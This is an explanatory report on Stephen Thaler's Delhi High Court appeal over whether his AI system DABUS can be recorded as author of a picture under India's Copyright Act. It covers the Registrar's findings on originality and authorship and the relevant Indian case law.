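# The Delhi High Court appeal on whether an AI system can be a copyright author

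## The appeal and the law behind it

The Delhi High Court has a pending appeal from Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, on whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can be the author of a work under Indian copyright law. In 2022 Thaler applied to register copyright in "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture that he says his AI system composed by itself. He named the system, DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience), as the author. The Registrar of Copyrights, who heads India's Copyright Office, refused the application on 31 August 2026 (*Copyright Office Order*, 2026).

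The appeal came before Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav on 26 November 2026. The judge issued notice and listed the case for further hearing in March 2027, according to Thyagarajan, in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*. Issuing notice is a procedural step in which the court formally tells the other side about the appeal and asks for a response, without deciding who is right.

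A ruling from Justice Kaurav may not end the matter. Section 72 of the Copyright Act, 1957 (the Act) gives anyone aggrieved by a final order of the Registrar three months to appeal to the High Court. Under the official text in Intellectual Property India's *Appeals*, a single judge hears the case but may refer it to a Bench (a panel of judges) at any stage. If the single judge decides the case, that decision can be appealed to a Bench within three months. Until April 2021, appeals from the Registrar went to a specialist Appellate Board.

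### Thaler, Abbott and the campaign for DABUS

Thaler has a PhD in physics and runs the technology company Imagination Engines. ThePrint's *If AI creates, who is the author* (2026) quotes him describing himself as someone who "built generative AI before it had a name". The description has some basis, since he published the picture in 2016, years before text-to-image generators became common, and by his account DABUS composed it without any prompt.

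Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey, has contributed most to the legal strategy. He leads the Artificial Inventor Project, which grew out of his scholarship. The lawyers listed on the project's *Team* page, who practise in countries including Canada, Japan and Israel, all work without a fee. Abbott appeared in the High Court as Thaler's authorised representative in April 2026 and joined one of the Registrar's hearings by video link the following month.

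The campaign began with patents. *Progress on AI patent legal cases* (Abbott, 2023) dated the campaign's start to 2018 and counted filings in 18 jurisdictions. WIPO (2019), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, described the applications' shared pattern of listing the AI as inventor and its owner as the person who would hold any patent. Thaler took the same approach to copyright in India, naming DABUS as author and himself as owner.

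The patent filings have mostly failed. In 2021 South Africa issued the first patent anywhere to name DABUS as inventor. The grant gives the legal argument little support, because South Africa does not examine the substance of patent applications, as The Artificial Inventor Project itself explains. Its patent office checks only formalities, including the inventor's name. A week after the grant, Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia accepted that an AI system could be an inventor, but Thaler lost that case on appeal. Bar and Bench reported that courts and patent offices in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have consistently refused to recognise DABUS as an inventor.

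The Artificial Inventor Project's *Resources* gives Abbott's reasons for naming the machine even though its owner is to have the rights. He argues that protecting AI output serves the purposes of patent and copyright law, and that a public record of the machine's role keeps ownership clear and stops people from taking credit for things they did not make. Abbott has written that the AI appears on the applications "not as a matter of providing rights to machines". Chirag Ahluwalia, one of Thaler's Indian lawyers, described the aim differently to ThePrint, as "the recognition of AI as an author". In June 2026 Thaler had to choose between these aims. A note in a public register might be enough to put the machine's role on record, but legal recognition of an AI author requires naming the AI in the author's column.

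Thaler has pursued copyright for the picture in only two countries. In the United States, the courts held that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. India looked more promising because its Copyright Act has an express rule for computer-generated works. Thaler also has a patent appeal before the Delhi High Court. Thyagarajan reports in *Can AI be considered inventor under patent law* that on 30 July 2026 the court asked the Indian Patent Office to respond to that appeal.

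### What copyright protects and who holds it

Copyright is a bundle of rights to control the copying, adaptation and translation of a creative work and its communication to the public. It protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself, a rule listed among the main points for applicants in Intellectual Property India's *Basic of Copyright About*. For example, anyone may paint a harbour at dusk, but copying another painter's picture of it requires permission. Protection for pictures other than photographs generally lasts 60 years, counted from the year after the author's death.

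A literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work must be original to be protected by copyright. The Act does not define "original", so Indian courts have supplied a definition. The leading authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak*, which the Registrar summarised as requiring independent creation with a minimal degree of creativity. A work need not be novel or good. Originality concerns the work itself, so someone can ask whether a picture is a copy, or too routine to qualify, before knowing who its author is.

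The author of a work is the person credited with it by law, usually the person who made it themselves. For a film, however, the author under Indian law is the producer, no matter how much the director or camera crew contributed.

Ownership concerns who may license the work, sell it or sue over it. Section 17 of the Act, which Intellectual Property India's *Ownership of Copyright and Rights of the Owner* reproduces, makes the author the first owner, with some exceptions. If a toy company's staff illustrator draws a bear as part of the job, the illustrator is the author, but the company is the first owner unless the two have agreed otherwise. The company can then transfer the copyright to a publisher, but only in a signed written document. The publisher becomes the owner, and the illustrator remains the author. Likewise, a customer who pays for a painted portrait is its first owner unless the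 customer and painter have agreed otherwise, although the painter is its author. A register entry can therefore name one person as author and another as owner, provided there is a legal route from the first to the second.

*ANI v. OpenAI* concerns a separate question: whether a company may train an AI system on protected works. In that case, the news agency ANI argues that Indian law provides for "fair dealing", not "fair use", according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

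### What registration adds

Copyright in India arises as soon as someone creates a work. Registration is optional under Section 45, by which an author, publisher, owner or other interested person "may" apply to have the work's particulars entered in the register. Registration is useful mainly as evidence. Section 48, as reproduced in Intellectual Property India's *Registration of Copyright*, makes the register prima facie evidence of what it contains, so a court will take an entry as correct until someone shows otherwise.

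The Registrar's refusal therefore took no copyright away from anyone, because if the picture qualifies for protection in India, it does so with or without an entry in the register. An entry on Thaler's terms would have given him a certificate he could use in a lawsuit and an official record naming DABUS as the author. The record evidently matters more to him, since he told the Registrar that no one else claims the picture and later turned down a chance to put his own name forward as author.

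An ordinary registration takes two to three months, according to Intellectual Property India. After a compulsory wait of 30 days for objections, an examiner checks the application and normally allows 45 days to fix any discrepancy. The Registrar must offer a hearing before rejecting any application. Thaler had particular trouble with one routine requirement. An applicant who claims to own a work but did not author it must attach a no-objection certificate from the author, and DABUS has no legal capacity to give one.

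### Section 2(d)

The whole dispute turns on one clause in the Act's definition of "author". Section 2(d)(vi) applies to "any literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work which is computer-generated", and it names as author "the person who causes the work to be created". Parliament added the clause in 1994, according to Thaler's submissions to the Registrar. It comes last in a list of six. The other five, in Intellectual Property India's *The Copyright Act, 1957* (1957), are these:

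| Clause | Kind of work | Author |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | Literary or dramatic work | The author of the work |
| (ii) | Musical work | The composer |
| (iii) | Artistic work other than a photograph | The artist |
| (iv) | Photograph | The person taking the photograph |
| (v) | Cinematograph film or sound recording | The producer |

Clause (i) is circular, and most of the others name whoever did the creative work. Clause (v) instead names the producer, defined elsewhere in Section 2 as "a person who takes the initiative and responsibility for making the work", which describes an organiser more than a maker. A company can fill that role and so be the author of a film in India. Thaler relied on this to argue that the Act already accepts authors who are not human.

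If a person had painted "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", clause (iii) would apply and the author would be the artist. Both Thaler and the Registrar treated the picture as computer-generated, so clause (vi) applies instead, under which the author is the person who caused the picture to be created. Thaler says that DABUS was the immediate cause and he was a more remote one, while the Registrar says that Thaler was the person who caused it. Section 2 is of limited help to the court because it defines "computer", which includes any electronic or similar device that can process information, but does not define "computer-generated", "causes" or "person".

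### From application to rejection

The official documents give different dates for the start of the case. The Delhi High Court's *Dr. Stephen L. Thaler versus Union of India & Anr* (2026) records Thaler's statement that he filed on 29 March 2022, but the Registrar gives 3 May 2022 for the same file, Diary No. 9356/2022-CO/A. The file may have been formally entered some weeks after it was submitted, though neither document explains the gap.

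In the form, Thaler described the picture as an artistic work first published in the United States in 2016. He listed himself as the publisher and DABUS as the author, giving the same street address in St. Charles, Missouri, for both. He claimed to own the copyright.

The Copyright Office responded more than a year later, on 31 July 2023, with a discrepancy letter asking Thaler to identify a person legally entitled to be the author. If the author and the applicant were to remain different, he would also need to supply a no-objection certificate or other proof of his title. Accounts of the letter differ on who could qualify as the author. The Registrar's later summary allowed a natural or a juristic person, the latter meaning an entity such as a company that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. ThePrint's *AI-generated art covered by India's copyright law* (2026), drawing on Thaler's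 court papers, reports that the office insisted on a natural person, which would rule out companies as well as machines.

Thaler replied on 25 August 2023. He repeated that DABUS had generated the picture autonomously and argued that Section 2(d)(vi) directly covered it. On 26 February 2024, the office fixed a hearing for 5 March. Thaler was travelling, and his lawyer asked the same day to move it to 15 March. Thaler says he never received a new date and waited two years. The Registrar's own history of the case skips from the August 2023 reply to April 2026.

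Thaler then filed a writ petition in the High Court under Article 226 of the Constitution, which lets the court order a public authority to do its duty. He asked the court to make the Registrar either grant or refuse the application. On 8 April 2026, the day before the court took up the case, the Copyright Office issued a hearing notice, which the government's lawyer handed over in court. Thaler's side agreed that the petition had served its purpose.

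Justice Tushar Rao Gedela closed the case on 9 April and asked the Registrar to expedite the hearing and "preferably conclude" it within eight weeks of 27 April. Press reports overstated the order. Bar and Bench wrote that the court had directed a decision within eight weeks, and ThePrint described the court as asking whether Indian law protects AI-generated art. The three-page order deals only with delay and contains no view on machine authorship, so it does not support Thaler's case in the present appeal.

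The High Court recorded that the notice of 8 April set the first hearing for 27 April, but the Registrar wrote that the notice set it for 29 April and listed the hearing under that date. On 7 May the Copyright Office sent Thaler a fuller set of objections. It asked him to justify the authorship entry, to show that a neural network's output could meet the standard of originality, and to explain how he could own copyright through an author that could not hold or transfer it.

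Six days later the Registrar appointed an amicus curiae, a lawyer who assists a tribunal independently of the parties, because the questions were new and reached well beyond one application. The appointment also provided someone to argue against Thaler, since no rival claimant had come forward. Rajeshwari Hariharan, a senior advocate, took the role without a fee. She supported Thaler on originality but argued against him on authorship and ownership, and the Registrar agreed with her on all three.

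Thaler answered the objections on 20 May, and the second hearing followed on 25 May. On 12 June the Registrar sent five more questions. These included whether DABUS had come into existence on its own, designed its own architecture, written its own source code and chosen its own training, and if not, which people were responsible. The Registrar also asked what made software a person able to own, enforce and assign copyright. The only plausible answer to the first question was no, which pointed back to Thaler as the person responsible.

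At the third hearing, on 24 June, the Registrar expressly gave Thaler the opportunity to enter himself as author. He declined, but was willing to appear as author if the register's remarks column also recognised DABUS as the generator of the picture. The Registrar regarded this as a conditional offer and held that it did not correct the form. The eight weeks that the High Court had suggested, counted from 29 April, ended that same day, but the decision did not come until 31 August. The main point of Thyagarajan's *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* was that the rejection followed Thaler's refusal to amend.

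### What the Registrar decided

The Indian Copyright Office published five main findings on the application:

1. The picture meets the requirement of originality, on the material that Thaler supplied.
2. DABUS is neither a human being nor a juristic person, so the Registrar cannot enter it as author.
3. On Thaler's own account of the facts, he is the person who caused the picture to be created, and he can therefore be its author in law.
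4. An entry with DABUS as author and Thaler as owner would conflict with the Act's rules on authorship, first ownership and assignment.
5. A descriptive reference to DABUS in the register could neither make it an author nor rescue an application that still names it as one.

The Registrar added that any extension of authorship or legal personhood to autonomous AI is a matter for Parliament. The Registrar also confined the findings to this application and declined to rule on other kinds of AI-assisted work, where the human contribution might be larger or smaller.

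Thaler persuaded the Registrar that a picture could be original even though no human had chosen its final form. His application failed because of the name he gave as author, which he had been free to change. He could still apply again with the author correctly identified, and separately ask for a neutral note about DABUS, though the Registrar did not promise to allow one.

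## Whether a picture composed by a machine can be original

Whether the Registrar was right to find the picture original depends partly on how DABUS produced it, and nearly all the information about that comes from Thaler and his company.

"A Recent Entrance to Paradise" shows railway tracks running through a stone archway among dense greenery, in distorted colours. Weber's *The inventor who fell in love with his AI* describes it as a hazy image of a railway tunnel's opening, hung with vivid purple flowers. Thaler's company dates the image to 2012. Thaler published it in Urbasm's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an online post with more than twenty images that he presented as the visions of a dying "synthetic brain". The series starts with heavenly scenes and gets darker, and one of the later images is titled "Retired Hell Admin Bldg".

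### How Thaler says DABUS made it

DABUS consists of many artificial neural networks. A neural network is a program made up of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and training adjusts those strengths until the network can recognise patterns in its examples. Thaler told the Registrar that the picture emerged from six stages, which the Indian Copyright Office recorded as follows:

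1. Training: the networks learn recurring patterns from pictures and text.
2. Association: the system links the visual material with words and concepts.
3. Perturbation: controlled changes to the networks' internal activity produce many candidate combinations.
4. Monitoring: other mechanisms inside the system pick out combinations that are significant or emerging.
5. Stabilisation: once a combination reaches a threshold level of activation, the system reinforces it.
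6. Output: the system converts the reinforced combination into an image.

The system cycles through these stages. Thaler gave Weber a simplified example of association, in which one network has learned to recognise wheels and another axles. Both respond to an axle because it is round, so they join into a chain. A long enough chain could represent a whole car, and the right amount of random disturbance could then turn it into a new design.

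Thaler supplied all the raw material. He used photographs he had taken himself, along with selected thesaurus entries and English sentences, and wrote short descriptions to connect the words with the photographs. According to him, there was no text prompt, and no human intervened while the system was generating the image. In a 2026 conversation reported by Mondaq, he said he had not edited the result either.

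Thaler's choice of material may have shaped the picture more than this account suggests. He nearly died at two after swallowing quinine pills and kerosene, and he remembers seeing a dark tunnel with a bright light. Weber thought the tunnel in the picture looked similar. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but someone who takes the photographs and picks the words has some influence over what a system can make from them.

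It is also unclear who picked this image. The Registrar sent Thaler questions but did not ask how many images DABUS had produced or how this one came to be published. Weber reports that the system produces a lot of drivel on the way to useful ideas, so a person may well have sorted through its pictures. Choosing this one would have been a human judgement about the picture, though made after it was complete.

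### What his company has published

The six stages broadly match a general description of DABUS by Imagination Engines, Thaler's company. In that description, the system starts as a swarm of disconnected networks, each containing related memories of words, images or sounds. "Carefully controlled chaos" makes them join and separate. Some form chains that represent complex ideas, and these connect to other chains that represent the ideas' likely consequences. For example, a chain for bristles set in a bamboo stalk might lead to one for cleaner teeth and less decay.

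Networks called novelty filters learn what is normal in the swarm and highlight departures from it. If a chain takes in a network that the company calls a "hot button", the system releases a simulated neurotransmitter that strengthens or destroys the chain. Thaler (2019) patented this design in the United States as *Electro-optical device and method for identifying and inducing topological states*, on an application filed in January 2015.

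Imagination Engines' *Machine Generated Art* describes how this picture was made and includes a detail missing from the account in the Registrar's order. The company says that "out of pure curiosity" it allowed connections within DABUS to be cut at random to simulate a dying brain. The order mentions only "controlled perturbation", which sounds more deliberate.

The more important detail is that a person had put the hot button for this picture into the system as an artificial memory. It was an image of a zone plate, a pattern of concentric rings, and it set off the surge that reinforced the whole chain of networks, whose merged memories make up the picture. The company compares this to the way nature equips people with hunger and a fear of falling, and maintains that no human guided the image. But a person had decided in advance what would trigger the reinforcement, which is the stage that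 most resembles an artist deciding to keep something. A court assessing the machine's contribution would therefore want to know about the zone plate.

According to the same company page, when DABUS generated faces with little disturbance, it slightly altered the faces it had stored. At higher levels of disturbance, it blended human faces with non-human ones, and the results varied much more. An earlier system produced nonsense when the disturbance was too great. The amount of disturbance therefore affects how far an image departs from the training pictures, but the order does not record the amount used for "A Recent Entrance to Paradise".

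There is some doubt about which system made the picture. In the 2016 post, Thaler attributed the whole series to a method he had patented in 1997. That year's patent covered an earlier invention, the Creativity Machine, in which one network generates ideas and another criticises them. In the American litigation, Judge Millett (2025) wrote that the Creativity Machine had made the picture and that Thaler had titled it, whereas Imagination Engines says the system generated the title. The doubt about which system made the picture may be mostly a matter of labels. The company describes DABUS in one place as an "advanced form of Creativity Machine" and in another as "an altogether different proposition".

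None of this suggests that a person secretly composed the picture. But the Registrar was relying on an applicant's description of an event in 2012, with little independent evidence to check it against. Weber saw DABUS running, on four computer towers with a camera filming the screens, but only years later, when it was analysing the stock market.

### The Indian test

The starting point is the English case *University of London Press v. University Tutorial Press* (1916), in which Mr Justice Peterson held that a work must originate from the author and not be copied from another work. It need not express an original or inventive thought.

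Indian courts followed this approach for decades and often protected works because of the effort put into them. In one 1980s case, a High Court protected a book of 1,500 tickets for tambola, a form of bingo, because preparing and arranging the numbers had taken skill and long hours of labour. Lawyers call this standard "sweat of the brow".

Justice Naolekar (2007) set a higher standard in *Eastern Book Company & Ors. v. D.B. Modak & Anr* (*Modak*), which lawyers usually cite by the year of its 2008 law report. Eastern Book Company publishes *Supreme Court Cases*, which reports the Indian Supreme Court's judgments. The company alleged that two rivals had copied its edited text into software they were selling on CD-ROM. Anyone may reproduce the judgments themselves, so the company could claim copyright only in what its editors had added.

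The Supreme Court of India considered two foreign tests. In *Feist*, a case about a telephone directory, the United States Supreme Court had rejected sweat of the brow and required a minimal degree of creativity. In *CCH*, a case about a law library's photocopies, the Supreme Court of Canada had considered a creativity requirement too strict and instead required an exercise of skill and judgment that was more than purely mechanical. Naolekar adopted the Canadian principle but also wrote that a work needs "a minimal degree of creativity", so the Indian test draws on both.

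Most of the company's additions failed this test. Its staff had added citations, completed the names of cases, corrected quotations and standardised the formatting. Naolekar accepted that this had taken considerable labour but called the skill and judgment involved trivial.

Three kinds of addition met the test for originality: the editors had divided the judgments into new paragraphs, numbered them for internal cross-references, and marked which judges agreed or dissented. Deciding where a paragraph should begin required an editor to understand the legal argument. Naolekar wrote that this was not a mechanical process because it took "careful consideration, discernment and choice". The rivals could keep selling the judgments but could not use these additions.

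*Modak* is an awkward authority for a dispute about a picture. Naolekar expressly limited the decision to court judgments in the public domain, but the Registrar and both sides treated it as the general test at the hearings. The reasoning is also inconsistent in places. One passage says that "original or innovative thoughts are necessary to establish copyright", and another says that novelty and innovative ideas are not required.

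### The objection and the replies

In its letter of 7 May 2026, the Copyright Office read *Modak* as requiring creativity "arising from human intellectual effort". It asked how a neural network's pattern recognition could qualify when Thaler admitted that no human aesthetic judgment had gone into the image. In the Office's view, the picture came from a "non-conscious, statistical pattern completion process", which is fundamentally different from human experience and intention.

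The Office described the technology as systems that learn from "vast datasets", which fits DABUS only loosely, since Thaler said he had used his own photographs. Imagination Engines says DABUS had been shown thousands of photographs by 2012, but not who took them. If Thaler took them all, he has a good answer to any suggestion of copying, because a picture assembled from his own photographs would not normally copy another artist's work.

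Thaler also disputed the Office's reading of the law, arguing that *Modak* did not decide that original expression can come only from direct human effort. He said the Registrar should ask whether the picture was independently generated, whether it was copied, and whether it had a minimum of expressive creativity. He pointed out that Section 2(d)(vi) expressly recognises computer-generated works, and said it would have little practical use if a person always had to exercise aesthetic judgment over the final form.

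The amicus curiae agreed with Thaler, arguing that DABUS's inability to be an author did not settle whether its output was creative. She said the picture had an identifiable arrangement of colours, forms and space, had not been shown to reproduce any earlier work, and was not the inevitable result of a simple command. She added that the Registrar should not apply personal artistic preferences.

The amicus sided with Thaler, so nobody at the hearings argued that the picture was unoriginal. The only challenge was the Office's objection, so nobody has yet argued forcefully against the finding.

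### What the Registrar found

Under the Registrar's test, an original work must not be copied, and it must not be commonplace, inevitable or mechanically predetermined. The picture met this test because it had its own arrangement of forms, colours, tones and space, and because nobody had given DABUS the composition in its final form.

The Registrar then answered the point about pattern completion by saying that statistical processing is part of how an image is produced, but does not show whether the image is copied or commonplace. This seems right as far as it goes, because people can take original photographs with a camera, which also works by a physical process without intentions. The harder problem is that a photographer normally chooses what to photograph, and Thaler says he made no comparable choice about this picture.

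*India Copyrght Office rules Thaler, not AI, can be author*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, compares the standard to the one in *Feist*. The American courts, however, first asked whether the picture had a human author.

A second line of reasoning in the order gives more weight to what Thaler did. The Registrar wrote that the generative process "must be examined as a whole". On this reasoning, if a person supplies and curates the inputs, then configures and starts a non-trivial process that produces an independent work, that work can still be original even if no human intervenes at the last stage. The person does not have to select every element of the image.

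The two lines of reasoning lead to the same result for Thaler, but they could lead to different results for other people. Suppose someone buys a trained program, supplies nothing and presses start. The resulting image could qualify as original if originality depends only on the finished image, but it might not if a person must also have curated the inputs and configured the process. The Registrar did not need to choose between these positions.

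The Registrar also made the finding only "for the limited purpose of the present registration proceedings" and on the material then available. There was no clear material to show that the picture had been copied from a specific source, but that does not prove that it had not been. The order does not compare the picture with the photographs used in training, though a comparison might be possible because Imagination Engines has published some of the images that contributed to the picture. If one of them were very close to the final composition, the case for originality would be weaker, even if Thaler had taken the photograph himself, because *Modak* requires more than a trivial variation on existing material.

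### Whether creativity needs a mind

The Registrar's wording differs importantly from that of *Modak*, where Naolekar asked whether the editors had exercised skill and judgment, which are things a person does. The Registrar asked instead whether the picture had "independently generated, non-trivial expressive character", which is a quality of the finished image and its origin. The Registrar's summary of the law mentioned "skill, judgment, and creative effort", but when applying the law to the picture, the Registrar did not say whose skill or judgment the composition reflected.

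The change of wording could alter the outcome of a case. Suppose an editor spends a week dividing a long judgment into paragraphs, and a program that places breaks at random happens to produce an identical text. Naolekar's reasons for protecting the paragraphs apply only to the editor, who had to read the judgment, understand it and do what the court called "brain work". Under the Registrar's wording, the program's version might qualify too.

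In *Originality Without Authorship*, a post on the Indian intellectual property blog SpicyIP, Nanda and Subramanian accept that the stages DABUS goes through resemble some accounts of human creativity, in which people generate possibilities, change them and select among them. But a similar sequence does not show similar judgment. On their reading, DABUS relies on random variation without any cognitive judgment, and the discernment and choice required in *Modak* may presuppose a human being. They leave this question open and do not say that the Registrar got the answer wrong.

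Material published by Imagination Engines gives this concern some support. The company says the closest thing to a critic in DABUS can be a sensor that detects when a hot button has joined a chain, and need not be a neural network. It is hard to call that detection discernment in Naolekar's sense, particularly when a person installed the hot button.

Thaler would reject this description of DABUS. His company calls it an "autonomous and feeling machine intelligence" that learned which themes appealed to it. If that were true, DABUS might have something like taste, and the objection would be much weaker. But there is no good evidence for it. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, looked through Thaler's website and told Weber, "My BS detectors scream." The Registrar's finding is easier to defend than Thaler's broader claims because it does not depend on machines having feelings.

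Nanda and Subramanian also warn against treating a system's opacity as evidence that it made a creative choice. Observers may know a network's inputs, design and output and still be unable to explain why it settled on one configuration over another. The warning applies more strongly to Thaler's claims than to the order, because the Registrar said it would be wrong to treat the computer as "the legal bearer of creativity".

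*Modak* gives some support to the Registrar's position. All the editors in that case were human, so the court had no reason to decide whether a machine's output could be original. The court also considered the product in part of its reasoning. It refused protection to "garden variety" changes, where an editor picks one of only a few available ways to express something. There are only a few ways to complete a citation but countless ways to depict a tunnel with flowers around it, so the picture easily passes that test.

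The best reply to the critics, though, comes from Section 2(d)(vi), as both Thaler and the amicus argued. If a work could be original only when a person had chosen its final form, that person would usually already be the author under the earlier clauses of the definition, as the writer, composer or artist. The separate rule for computer-generated works would then cover little, and courts are reluctant to read a provision so that it has almost no effect.

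This argument also has limits. Section 2(d)(vi) defines who the author is, but the originality requirement comes from Section 13. That section protects films and sound recordings without using the word "original", but it requires artistic works to be "original" and makes no exception for computer-generated ones. Parliament must have expected some computer-generated works to be original, but it did not say that all of them would be. The clause could still be useful if originality required some human creativity. For instance, if a composer wrote the rules for a program and kept the best of its melodies, the clause would remove any doubt about who the author was.

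The finding is therefore safest if it rests on the narrower of the Registrar's two grounds, that Thaler selected the material, configured the system and started a process that was far from routine. The zone plate would strengthen that ground because it is another contribution by a person. But the more the picture's originality depends on what Thaler did, the harder it becomes for him to argue that DABUS, not he, caused the picture to be created.

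## Who causes a computer-generated work to be created

Thaler and the Registrar agree on most of the facts. Thaler built DABUS, gave it photographs and words, and set it running, and DABUS then produced the picture without anyone intervening. The two sides disagree about which of these facts amounts to causing the work to be created under Section 2(d)(vi), and the High Court will have very little case law on this question.

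### Where the clause came from

The Act's definition of "author" had no entry for computers until Parliament added clause (vi) in 1994. The earlier terms described what a human does in making each type of work, according to Singhal (2026) in *Can the Indian Copyright Act Accommodate Fully Autonomous AI Generated Output?*, a SpicyIP post published three months before the Registrar's decision. Singhal notes that Parliament has amended the Act each time it has extended protection to something new, such as computer programs or performers' rights, and argues that courts should not stretch the clause to cover autonomous AI.

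Thaler told the Registrar that Parliament had added the clause to deal with computer-generated works and to clarify who their authors are. Singhal thinks Parliament meant works that people produced with computers as tools, and calls it anachronistic to apply the clause to a machine working alone.

The Act does not settle the point because it never defines "computer-generated", so an Indian court has to infer the clause's scope from the term itself. British law has a similar clause but defines a computer-generated work as one with no human author, as *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works* (Goold, 2021) explains. The British clause therefore applies to cases where nobody did the creative work in the ordinary sense.

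The wider reading of those two words fits the language better than Singhal's, since few people would call a novel computer-generated just because its author typed it on a laptop. The clause's age is a weak objection to the wider reading, because courts often apply old statutes to machines that legislators had never seen. Nobody at the Registrar's hearings argued for the narrow reading. If Singhal is right, though, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" may fall outside the clause, and the picture would then have no author and no copyright.

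In February 2024 a junior commerce minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that existing copyright and patent law was well equipped to protect AI-generated works and that India needed no separate category of rights. Thaler relied on the statement as an official interpretation of the Act. It gives him little help, because the minister did not discuss who the author of such a work would be and described copyright as protecting "works created by legal persons". The Registrar accepted that the Act can protect AI-generated works but held that a ministerial reply cannot change who their author is.

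### Human authors in the Delhi High Court

Several Delhi High Court judgments appear to require a human author, but none of them interprets Section 2(d)(vi), so they offer limited guidance on this question.

The earliest ruling, Narain (1993) in *Rupendra Kashyap vs Jiwan Publishing House (P) Ltd. And Ors*, concerned school examination papers. The Central Board of Secondary Education had given one publisher, Rupendra Kashyap, an exclusive licence to print its past papers, and Kashyap sued two rivals for printing them too. As the High Court later summarised the ruling, an examination paper's author is whoever compiles the questions, and that is "a natural person, a human being, and not an artificial person". The Board could claim copyright only by proving that it had engaged people to write the papers under contracts that gave it the copyright. Justice Narain ruled on 16 December 1993, before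 Parliament added clause (vi), so his ruling cannot be an interpretation of that clause.

The same lawsuit produced a second ruling after the amendment. Lahoti (1996), in *Rupendra Kashyap vs Jiwan Publishing House*, granted Kashyap a temporary injunction and treated it as beyond doubt that the person who sets an exam paper is its author. The Board prescribed the syllabus and the level of difficulty, gave guidelines so that candidates could finish in time, and had a moderator check the paper and require changes. Justice Lahoti held that this amounted to "direction or control", which made the Board the first owner of the copyright under a special rule for public undertakings, but not the author.

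This ruling poses a problem for the Registrar. The Board had more control over the wording of an examination paper than Thaler says he had over the composition of the picture, yet the Board was not the paper's author. Thaler can therefore be the picture's author only if "causes" in clause (vi) covers people whom the ordinary rule for literary works excludes.

The next two cases were disputes between companies and former employees. In *Tech Plus Media Private Ltd versus Jyoti Janda & Ors*, Endlaw (2014) dismissed a technology news publisher's claim over databases that contained little more than the email addresses of people who had visited its website. He wrote that a company "is incapable of being the author of any work in which copyright may exist", although it can own copyright under an agreement with the author. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a company can be the author of a film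 under clause (v). Justice Endlaw later described the ruling more narrowly, as one about literary works.

He did so in the Delhi High Court's *Navigators Logistics Ltd. Versus Kashif Qureshi & Ors* (2018), where a freight company accused former staff of taking its customer list. He held that the company could not be the author of the list and that it had not said who was. The omission mattered because copyright in an unpublished work depends on whether its author is an Indian citizen or lives permanently in India. He rejected the copyright claim for this reason and because the list lacked originality.

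In *Navigators*, Endlaw recalled that when he was a practising lawyer, his smartphone had generated a list of his clients from the contacts he entered, and he had never thought of himself as its author. Such a list is at least arguably a computer-generated literary work under clause (vi), and the person who entered the contacts is the obvious candidate for having caused it to be created. But Endlaw did not mention the clause anywhere in his discussion of copyright.

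*Navigators* is also weaker authority than it was. In *Transformative Learning Solutions Pvt. Ltd. & Anr. versus Pawajot Kaur Baweja & Ors*, Shankar (2023) summarised the *Navigators* ruling on authorship as requiring a claimant to identify the author in its pleadings, which is a much narrower rule than a ban on corporate authors. Navigators Logistics then appealed, and Conventus Law reports that a Division Bench overturned the dismissal of its case. The Delhi High Court gave that judgment, *Navigators Logistics Ltd v. Kashif Qureshi & Ors* (2024), on 20 November 2024.

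The Registrar cited none of these cases and took a broader view of authorship, accepting that a company can be an author where the Act allows it. If Justice Kaurav follows the older rulings on human authors, they will count against recognising DABUS as an author, but they will not establish who causes a computer-generated work to be created.

### Thaler's argument

Thaler first argues, as he did about originality, that a rule written for computer-generated works would do little if a human still had to execute them.

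He reads the word "causes" as requiring the Registrar to find out how the work came into existence, and in particular what or who brought about its final form and composition. On this reading, it does not matter whether a human drew or selected anything.

Thaler describes his own part in creating the image as "antecedent and upstream", because he designed, configured and trained DABUS. He calls DABUS the "immediate and operative cause", because it carried out the process that produced the image. On this account, if the author is whoever caused the final composition, the author is DABUS. That conclusion also requires DABUS to be a "person", which raises a separate set of arguments.

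According to the Indian Copyright Office, Thaler also submitted that naming him as author would give full credit to a human who neither made the picture directly nor, perhaps, had the skill to make it. He argued that this would devalue authorship by putting AI output on the same footing as the work of human artists. He says he wants DABUS in the author's column only to show where the picture came from, and accepts that the system cannot hold or enforce any rights.

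The point about honesty has some force, because a person who looked up the picture and saw only Thaler's name would probably assume that he had painted or designed it. But this is an argument about what the register should disclose, and it does not show that "causes" means "immediately causes". The Act also credits people with works they could not have made themselves. A film's producer is its author even if they cannot act, light a scene or write dialogue.

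A more serious weakness in the causal argument is what Thaler said about ownership. He claimed the copyright as the person "at whose instance, and through whose arrangements, the work came into existence". He also said that the picture emerged only after he had taken the necessary upstream steps and "caused DABUS to generate outputs", which is very close to the wording of Section 2(d)(vi). His position requires that he did enough to own the picture without having caused it, and he has not explained where that line falls.

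### The Registrar's answer

The Registrar started from the structure of Section 2(d), which assigns an author to each kind of work. On this view, the section is "a self-contained scheme of statutory attribution", in which Parliament has already decided who the author is. In clause (vi), Parliament mentioned the computer in describing the work but gave authorship to a person. The Registrar inferred that the machine that generates a work need not be its author.

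Two examples, the first borrowed from the amicus curiae, were meant to show that being close to the finished product does not make someone an author. Researchers, editors, typists and printers work on a manuscript before it becomes a book, but the writer is its author. A play needs actors, directors and lighting technicians, but its author is the playwright.

These examples do not quite fit, because a typist or an actor works on something another person has already composed, whereas Thaler's case is that DABUS did the composing. A closer comparison would be a ghostwriter who writes a celebrity's memoirs, or a painter working on commission. The ghostwriter and the painter are the authors under the ordinary clauses of Section 2(d), even though someone else had the idea and started the project. Those clauses would favour DABUS if it were a human being.

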